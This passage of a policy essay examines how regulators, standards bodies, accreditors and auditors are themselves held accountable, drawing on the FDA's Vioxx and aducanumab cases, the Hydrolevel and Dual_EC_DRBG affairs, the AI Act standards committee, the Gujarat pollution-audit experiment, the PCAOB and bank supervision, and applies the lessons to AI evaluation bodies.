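In November 2004 Graham told a Senate committee that Vioxx might have caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. FDA officials disputed the estimate. The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, recommended reforms in 2006, and Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act in 2007. The act let the agency order new warnings and further studies, and required it to build what became Sentinel. It also required manufacturers to publish more trial results. Graham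 and some senators had wanted the safety staff to be independent of the drug center, but Congress did not make that change.

The reforms addressed real weaknesses, but they came eight years after the approval and required a dissenter willing to testify against the agency, a scandal that millions of patients could understand, and senators who kept asking questions.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis predicted failure. That October it said that more complete data from one trial showed a benefit at a high dose, though the other trial still showed none.

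The FDA and Biogen jointly wrote a briefing document for the FDA's advisory committee that favored aducanumab, though an FDA statistician disagreed in an appendix. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the successful trial, taken on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval anyway because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients.

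Three committee members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, a coauthor of Daval and colleagues' study of committee votes. The next month Woodcock, by then acting commissioner, asked the inspector general to investigate. In December 2022, two House committees reported that the FDA and Biogen had been in contact at least 115 times in a year and did not record all of these exchanges. Forrest and colleagues recount that the congressional inquiry called the review "atypical" and found inappropriate collaboration with the company. In January 2025, the inspector general raised concerns about the accelerated approvals of 3 of 24 drugs examined, including aducanumab.

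None of these inquiries took the drug off the market. Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, had the decisive effect when it chose in April 2022 to pay for such drugs only for patients in clinical trials. Few people could afford a price that had started at $56,000 a year. In Europe, the EMA's committee recommended refusing the drug in December 2021, and Biogen withdrew its application. In January 2024 Biogen gave up on aducanumab and stopped the trial meant to confirm whether it worked.

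The approval process was plainly poor, but it is less clear whether the decision gave false reassurance about the drug. Lecanemab, a related drug that also removes amyloid, later slowed patients' decline modestly in a trial and won full approval. Because Biogen ended its aducanumab trial, nobody is likely to learn whether that drug would have done the same.

### Rejection letters and political pressure

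Until 2025, the FDA generally kept secret its letters explaining to companies why it wouldn't approve their drugs. In 2015, FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with what the companies had announced. In 11 cases the company had issued no press release, and in 13 others the release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Investors and patients could not tell whether the agency had been too strict or the drug was bad.

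In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 more, many for drugs still not approved, and promised to publish future letters promptly. This let outsiders criticize some of the agency's less visible decisions. But in November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that publication seemed to have stopped. The European reports on refused drugs are a more dependable source because EU law requires them.

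The fast-review program in that headline was a project of Marty Makary, commissioner from 2025 to 2026. It gave favored companies vouchers for a review within one or two months. Representative Jake Auchincloss complained in a letter to Makary that nobody outside the agency could tell who had chosen the first nine recipients or how, and that an earlier letter had gone unanswered. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers, none of them issued since Makary left in May. The department says the pilot continues.

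The agency also faced pressure from above. In July 2025 Prasad, who had studied the FDA's revolving door before running its center for vaccines and gene therapies, left after a dispute over a gene therapy and attacks by a conservative activist close to President Trump. Prasad returned within two weeks. Makary resigned after conflicts with drug company executives, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups. This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026), summarizing an Associated Press report, says that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. reportedly decided to remove Makary and the White House approved the decision. Shortly before leaving, Makary had abruptly agreed to authorize fruit-flavored e-cigarettes.

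In November Makary accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). He had been forced out, which gave him a motive to make the accusation, and it does not show that politics changed the outcome of any particular drug review. In older data, from 1997 to 2006, the party in power made no difference to how the FDA treated its committees' advice. Removing a commissioner to get different decisions would be a way to control the agency rather than hold it to account.

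In November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace Makary after some Republican senators wavered. On November 30 Kennedy named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term. If they are right, the Senate will have stopped one nominee without getting a vote on the person running the agency. The FDA also has more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), so it has fewer experts to resist pressure or notice mistakes.

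### What AI institutes could copy

An AI institute could adopt several of these practices without new powers. It could publish its staff's disagreements about a model, with dangerous details removed, and explain why it did not ask an outside panel for advice. It could let a developer request a re-examination by different staff, as the EMA lets drug companies do, and let a qualified outsider request one when the finding was favorable. It could also restrict the jobs its staff take after they leave. Public votes would be harder to copy because much of the evidence is secret, though a panel with access to it could publish the vote count and each member's reasons.

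Other parts of the system depend on the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Manufacturers submit nearly complete data because they cannot sell the drug otherwise, while the British institute has to ask AI developers for access and can be refused. Fees are tolerable partly because companies cannot choose another regulator. An appeal to a court needs a decision with legal force, which a British or American test report lacks. Sentinel would do little good if the FDA could not act on Sentinel's findings. Among AI bodies, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having the FDA's power, since it can fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

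The FDA's power to block drugs also gives people a reason to pressure it, whereas drug companies have little reason to lobby against an opinion they can ignore. If an AI institute gained the power to block a model, developers would need a way to appeal against false alarms. The institute's staff would need legal protection from ministers and presidents, who would have much more reason to interfere.

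## Who checks the bodies that write standards and accredit certifiers?

The FDA examines each new drug itself, but governments leave much of the work of checking boilers, toys and encryption software to others. A standards body writes down what a safe product must do, and other organizations check products against the standard. The EU's AI Act relies on the same method, and American plans for independent verification organizations could eventually do so too. A mistake in a standard can do more damage than a mistake in one evaluation, because everyone who follows the standard repeats it.

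### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Most standards bodies are private and cannot make law, but legislatures can adopt their standards by reference. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code, which 46 American states and all but one Canadian province had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* in 1982. Governments can also require that the products they buy meet a standard. American federal agencies, for example, must use encryption products validated against NIST's standards.

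In the EU, the European Commission asks a standards body for a "harmonized" standard to support a law, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, companies that follow a cited standard are then automatically deemed to comply with the part of the law it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A company may comply in another way, but it must then prove that its way is good enough. Most firms find that impractical, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

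AEF-1, the standard that AI evaluators wrote for themselves, has no legal force yet, but it would gain some if a state required licensed evaluators to follow it.

### Certifiers, accreditors and their peers

A certifier checks a product or a company against a standard. An accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. The international standard ISO/IEC 17011 sets out how accreditors should work. They examine a certifier's records, watch its staff carry out assessments, and repeat the full review at least every five years. Testing laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and the accreditor looks for outliers.

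Accreditors evaluate one another. In Europe, a team from other countries' accreditors visits each national accreditor about every four years and observes some of its assessments. If the accreditor passes, the other countries accept certificates from the certifiers it has accredited. EU law allows only one accreditor per country and forbids accreditors to compete, so a certifier cannot shop for a lenient one, though companies can still shop among certifiers.

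| Check | What it can detect | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier checks a product or company | Failed tests, missing documents, departures from the standard | Dangers the standard leaves out, and fraud hidden from inspectors |
| Accreditor checks the certifier | Untrained staff, conflicts of interest, poor records, odd laboratory results | Wrong verdicts in cases it did not sample |
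| Other accreditors check the accreditor | Superficial assessments, outside pressure, missing procedures | Individual certifiers' mistakes, and weaknesses all accreditors share |

Certifiers can fail at their own part of this work. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. But a bad standard undermines every check that relies on it. Suppose a standard requires AI evaluators to give a model 20 flags to capture and pass it if it captures fewer than 10. The invented model from earlier captures 6 and passes. An accreditor would notice if the evaluator had used only 15 flags, and the accreditor's peers would notice if the accreditor never checked. Nobody would check whether a more determined attacker could get the model to capture 11, because the standard doesn't require it.

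The rules for accreditors are themselves standards. In February 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision on harmonized standards for accreditation. Accreditors help write ISO/IEC 17011, so peer evaluators judge them against rules they helped choose.

### A boiler code used against a competitor

A heating boiler can explode if its water runs low, so ASME's code requires a device that cuts off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971, a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer. Hydrolevel's device had a short delay before cutting off the fuel, because surging water in a boiler can make the level seem to dip for a moment.

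John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a time delay, and worded it to get the answer no. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, as they did with all such questions, and Hardin wrote the reply. He treated the reply as unofficial, which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it.

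The reply said that a device with a delay gave no positive assurance of safety. But a delay did not necessarily make a device unsafe, since one placed high enough on the boiler could still act in time. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff nonetheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained in 1972. ASME answered that the code did not prohibit delays, but added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and cleared everyone, without discovering that James had helped write the original question. His role became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1973 internal memo that credited James with skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products".

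Certifiers and accreditors could not have caught this, because they would have applied ASME's interpretation. A journalist, a Senate subcommittee and a determined victim exposed it.

In 1982 the court held ASME liable by six votes to three. Five of those six justices held that ASME was responsible for what its volunteers appeared to do on its authority, even if it had neither endorsed the scheme nor gained from it. Customers had believed the reply because it came from ASME, and the five justices reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to stop its volunteers from abusing its name. The dissenters pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone and might stop answering them to protect itself. They also thought the penalty fell on the wrong party. The trial court had awarded more than $7 million against a nonprofit with an annual budget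 of about $12 million, while the two companies behind the scheme had settled for a total of $800,000. ASME eventually paid $4.75 million.

ASME kept answering written questions but began publishing all of them with its replies. In a few cases, the review for publication turned up technical errors, which ASME corrected. This reform took little effort and addressed the actual weakness better than a list of members' employers would have, because ASME could easily have known where James worked but didn't know who had written the letter.

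### The suspect algorithm at NIST

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four ways to generate them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

The algorithm uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. Multiplying a point by *s* means adding it to itself *s* times. At each step, the algorithm computes *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate. It then computes *sP* and takes the first coordinate of that point as the new secret. Now suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The output omits 16 bits of the coordinate, so this person tries all 65,536 possibilities to recover *sQ*, and multiplies by *d*:

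*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

That gives the next secret, which gives every later output. Nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but whoever chose the points could have started with *d*. The NSA supplied the points, though nobody has publicly shown that it kept *d*.

NIST had several chances to act. In 2004, one of its cryptographers asked where *Q* came from, and a contractor replied that the NSA had forbidden discussing it publicly. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference how the trapdoor could work. NIST kept recommending the algorithm for another six years. The standard let users generate their own points, but products had to use the NSA's to pass NIST's validation.

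NIST filled almost every role in this chain. It wrote the standard, accredited the testing laboratories through one program, and validated the products through another, run jointly with the Canadian government. The laboratories checked whether a product implemented the algorithm as written, so a correct implementation of a weak algorithm passed. That check was also unreliable. In December 2013 the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed that a bug had made their version of Dual_EC unusable, although it had passed validation.

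In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and suspicion fell on Dual_EC. Within days, NIST advised against using the algorithm, and it formally removed it in 2015. By then Dual_EC had probably done harm. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks had used it with a different *Q*, and in 2012 unknown intruders replaced that point with their own, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change in 2015.

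NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review what had gone wrong. Their July 2014 report included an individual assessment from each expert, so readers could see where they differed. They found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted new rules for its cryptographic standards, committing to openness, balance and a clearer record of the NSA's contributions.

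The reforms did not end the suspicion. In 2022 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA over newer standards. Still, the review did hold NIST accountable, because capable outsiders had access to the agency's records and the reasons were published. But it came seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning, and only because of a leak. Outsiders could comment on the algorithm throughout, and some had found the problem, but nobody could make NIST answer them.

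### Public competitions

NIST had already run a better process. In 1997 it invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new encryption standard. Fifteen designs qualified, and the teams attacked one another's designs in public, because each team gained if a rival's design failed. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians and published its reasons. The design became the Advanced Encryption Standard, which took effect in 2002 and is still used around the world.

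The competition took nearly five years from the announcement to the final standard. A later one, for encryption that could resist quantum computers, took almost eight, from a call for proposals in December 2016 to the first standards in August 2024. In 2022, outside researchers broke two of the remaining candidates, Rainbow in a weekend and SIKE in about an hour, each on an ordinary computer. Both had withstood more than four years of public attack, and NIST might have approved one of them if it had hurried.

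### Europe's top court and harmonized standards

The EU's Court of Justice has made harmonized standards easier to question. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had used crushed stone under a youth center in Dublin, and the floors cracked when pyrite in the stone swelled. The parties disagreed about whether the stone met a harmonized standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a document written by a private body. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, had to monitor its drafting in detail, and had given it legal effect by citing it.

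The European Commission says it tightened its procedures in response by issuing new guidance for officials who check standards and adopting a more formal way of citing them. Judges still consider a bad standard only when somebody brings a dispute, and damage may already have occurred by then.

If standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. The nonprofits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonized standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure. The ruling threatens the standards bodies' income, because they and their members sell copies.

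The ruling covered finished standards. The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and lists of participants are not law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. The European Ombudsman's letter of April 30, 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the court took no position on such documents. The public can therefore read the standards but cannot find out who argued for them, which is the information Hydrolevel most needed.

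### The committee writing the AI Act's standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked it for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This is the largest attempt so far to write AI safety rules by consensus, though the standards don't cover testing frontier models. The European Ombudsman observed that the work involves "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. For example, somebody must decide how much worse a hiring tool may perform for one group of applicants than for another. Much depends on the standards because most developers of these systems will assess themselves, without an outside certifier.

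*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that technology companies are writing their own rules. The group identified 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 55 percent came from companies and consultancies, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). The group counted 16 percent from academia and 9 percent from civil society.

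The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because some independents are consultants, whom the campaigners grouped with companies. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, because the questionnaire's results are on a closed platform and the Commission holds no official figures. The committee's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

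The Commission replied that writing such standards takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies will be their main users. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason to let companies take part but a poor reason to conceal who they are, since disclosing that an expert works for Microsoft would not make them less expert.

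The EU also funds groups that represent consumers, trade unions, small firms and the environment in standard-setting. The small-business group chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions' group leads a team on inclusiveness. But these groups told the Commission that the long process and the cost of attending remain obstacles. These obstacles affect large companies much less.

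The Commission also checks standards during drafting, before it approves the final text. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work but cannot vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found, among other problems, that the technical requirements had the wrong level of detail. The Commission also decided that an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable for the act's rules on quality management, because "risk" means something different in the standard and the act. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it.

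On November 25, 2026, after a fourteen-month inquiry, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards, but encourages it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Ombudsman can only suggest such changes.

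### What the delays cost

The committee missed its 2025 deadline. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the committee's size and diversity, and partly to the Commission's request for standards in areas where no established method existed.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up their work on standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts to make the standards available by the end of 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) explains that drafts that won a favorable vote at the public comment stage could skip the final vote. Anyone in a member country could still comment. The law firm CMS reported that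 several committee members feared the changes would undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because a small drafting group gives more influence to people who can work on standards nearly full-time, and many of them work for large companies.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, five years after the committee's founding and three years after the Commission's request. It took legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had moved the main deadline for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, citing the late standards as one reason. People will therefore go sixteen months without protections that the legislature had already enacted, mainly because the technical details and national enforcement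 bodies were not ready.

### Test methods that change within months

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as a set of requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to run and check its own work. Such procedures change slowly, which may help explain why this standard came first. They also provide little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

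Methods for testing frontier models change much faster than committees like JTC 21 write standards. A committee that had begun a standard for cyber tests in mid-2023 and worked at JTC 21's pace would have published it in mid-2026. If the standard had followed the methods used in the committee's early years, it might have let models use the open internet during tests, the practice behind the British AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026. The institute could change its rules within weeks. A committee would have had to reopen the standard, gather comments and persuade its members again, and in the EU the old version would have kept its legal effect until the Commission replaced the citation.

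Accreditation could make outdated evaluation methods harder to replace. An accreditor checks whether an evaluator follows the approved method, so an evaluator could pass by using an outdated method and might have to justify improving on it. Proficiency testing, which compares evaluators' results on the same item, would also be difficult. Laboratories can measure identical pieces of steel for years, but developers alter or retire their models, and the same model can score differently in two runs of the same test.

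Europe used a faster procedure for the most capable models. The AI Act called for a code of practice, and the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft it. They worked from September 2024 to July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission has since endorsed the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The experts finished in ten months partly because they could settle the text themselves after reading the comments, without needing everyone's consent. This gave them the kind of discretion that consensus procedures are meant to prevent.

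## Does changing who picks, pays and inspects the auditor make audits more truthful?

Even when a standard specifies exactly what to measure, auditors may not report what they found. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists changed who chose, paid and checked pollution auditors, then had the pollution measured again to see whether the auditors had told the truth. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on evaluators of AI.

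### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly audits of industrial plants that were likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reported to the state pollution board. Auditors needed scientific degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could bar anyone who filed a false report.

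*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping measurements. The board did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the economists put a randomly chosen half under a new system that assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 percent of these auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check,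 but the colleges came unannounced.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the economists calculated

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

and averaged the results, so an auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

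Late in the second year, the colleges also visited some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but only 41 percent of the back-checks did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors were apparently inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the limit.

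The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms. Some cheating continued, since 39 percent of the new system's particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raise this figure, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because more truthful reports reduced pollution mainly where the board was likely to act on them. The board seldom threatened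 to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off the utilities when a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which change mattered most, because they introduced the changes as a package. They argue that each part needs the others. Without random assignment, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still win clients, and without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, but something else may have changed at the same time. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors. The trial also didn't test who would pay for such a system permanently, because the researchers had raised the money for the pool.

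It is easy to remeasure pollution or recount the flags a model captures, but nobody could check METR's guess about how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. An AI evaluator paid for accuracy would therefore have a reason to prefer questions with checkable answers, which may not be the most important questions. A one-year assignment might also be too short. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they do inside an AI company.

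### Inspecting financial auditors

American public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. Until 2002 the large accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time that Enron, whose accounts Andersen had approved, went bankrupt. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its directors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. The board's record gives some idea of what inspection can do when the client still pays.

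Each year the board inspects every firm that audits more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors read the working papers from audits they choose. The board can fine or bar auditors. It publishes its reports without naming the clients, and keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Fees on public companies and broker-dealers pay for the board, according to Thomson Reuters, so an audit firm cannot withhold its inspector's funding. Only two of the board's five members may be accountants.

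Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested whether inspection makes a difference by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments, including China's, had refused to let the US audit oversight board inspect auditors in their countries. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that refuse inspectors differ from others in many ways, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized one.

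Auditors might also have issued more warnings simply to please the inspectors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) examined this possibility in audits of internal controls, the procedures companies use to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. When inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's work on these controls, the firm then judged more of its clients' controls inadequate, including more of those at clients whose accounts were actually misstated. This suggests the audits had become more accurate as well as harsher. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for some of the extra work.

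China stopped blocking the board's inspections after Congress threatened in a 2020 law to ban trading in companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. The board's first inspections, in 2022, found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it examined at KPMG's mainland firm and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. Eight audits are a small sample, and inspectors often pick risky ones, but the results fit Lamoreaux's.

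### How KPMG got the inspection lists

Inspectors keep secret which audits they will examine, for the same reason that Gujarat's colleges arrived unannounced. In 2015 KPMG, which had done much worse than its rivals in inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the board, and he brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. Another board employee, Cynthia Holder, passed on information before joining KPMG. A third, Jeffrey Wada, leaked later lists while hoping for a job there. KPMG staff reopened the files of the listed audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors saw it.

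An internal source alerted KPMG's leadership in early 2017, and the firm dismissed five partners, including the head of its audit practice. Federal prosecutors charged six people in 2018. The next year, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over the scheme and staff cheating on training exams. The scheme undermined the inspections and made their results weaker evidence of audit quality, because a firm that knows which audits inspectors will read can improve its results without improving its other audits. An AI evaluator could do the same if it learned which of its tests another team would repeat.

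### The audit board since 2025

The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called this oversight "a crucial check on the considerable authority" the board has over audit firms, according to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The SEC and Congress have recently used their power over the board to shrink it. In 2025 the board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026) gives the 2026 budget as $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than in 2025, with the chairman's pay cut by 52 percent. The board expected its staff to fall from 864 at the end of 2025 to 817 at the end of 2026.

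In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). In November it adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Investors rely on audits but don't choose the auditors, so losing an office that spoke for them may matter more than the modest budget cuts.

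*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results for the six largest firms in their latest inspections. Either better audits or gentler inspections could explain this, and finding out which would require reinspecting a sample. The PCAOB also plans to focus more on firms' quality control systems, according to its *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. That could stop a mistake from recurring across hundreds of audits. But if inspectors read fewer individual audits as a result, they could miss a firm that follows good procedures and still reaches bad conclusions. The SEC's inspections of rating agencies have this weakness.

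### Two sets of bank supervisors

Anthropic compares METR's team to bank supervisors, and researchers and investigators know a good deal about how bank supervisors behave. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied state-chartered American banks. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, using the same rules and the same five-point scale. Neither the bank nor the supervisors choose whose turn it is, so differences between state and federal grades are evidence of how the supervisors differ.

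Federal supervisors lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then reversed some of the cuts. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, so the federal grades were probably more accurate. There was no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the leniency. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

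Because two agencies graded the same banks in turn, outsiders could measure how lenient each one was, which nobody can yet do for METR.

### Supervisors at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and had staff working inside them before the 2008 crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed, who said staff sought consensus, feared contradicting their superiors and deferred too much to banks. One told him that capture set in within three weeks on the job.

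Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. In one recording, her colleagues prepare to question Goldman about a deal that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady, and then ask about it very gently.

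The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra only for poor performance, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true. The recordings are one examiner's selection, but they match what other staff had told Beim before Segarra arrived. After the broadcast, the Federal Reserve ordered a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers. These examiners were reluctant to confront a bank even though they had a legal right to see its records, a right that embedded AI evaluators lack.

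### Reviews that the law requires

A 1991 US law requires a review when a bank failure costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, now $50 million. The inspector general of the bank's federal supervisor must report within about six months on why the loss happened and how the agency supervised the bank, and must recommend ways to prevent another such loss. Because the size of the loss triggers the review, the agency cannot avoid it by deciding that it did nothing wrong.

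Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, costing the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16 billion. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw. In a review published on April 28, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk and intended to lower its grade for this, but had not done so by the time it failed.

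Barr was in charge of supervision when the bank collapsed, so he was partly reviewing his own department. He published confidential examination records, which let outsiders check his account, but he partly blamed looser rules and gentler supervision adopted before he took office. Another Federal Reserve governor, Michelle Bowman, called for an independent outside review.

The inspector general's report followed in September 2023 and found that the approach to supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity, and that examiners should have looked more closely at its interest-rate risk. The Government Accountability Office and California's bank regulator also criticized the supervisors for acting too slowly, so Barr's review is not the only source for the main conclusion. However, the Federal Reserve's chair appoints its inspector general, and two senators from opposing parties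 proposed in 2023 that the president do so instead.

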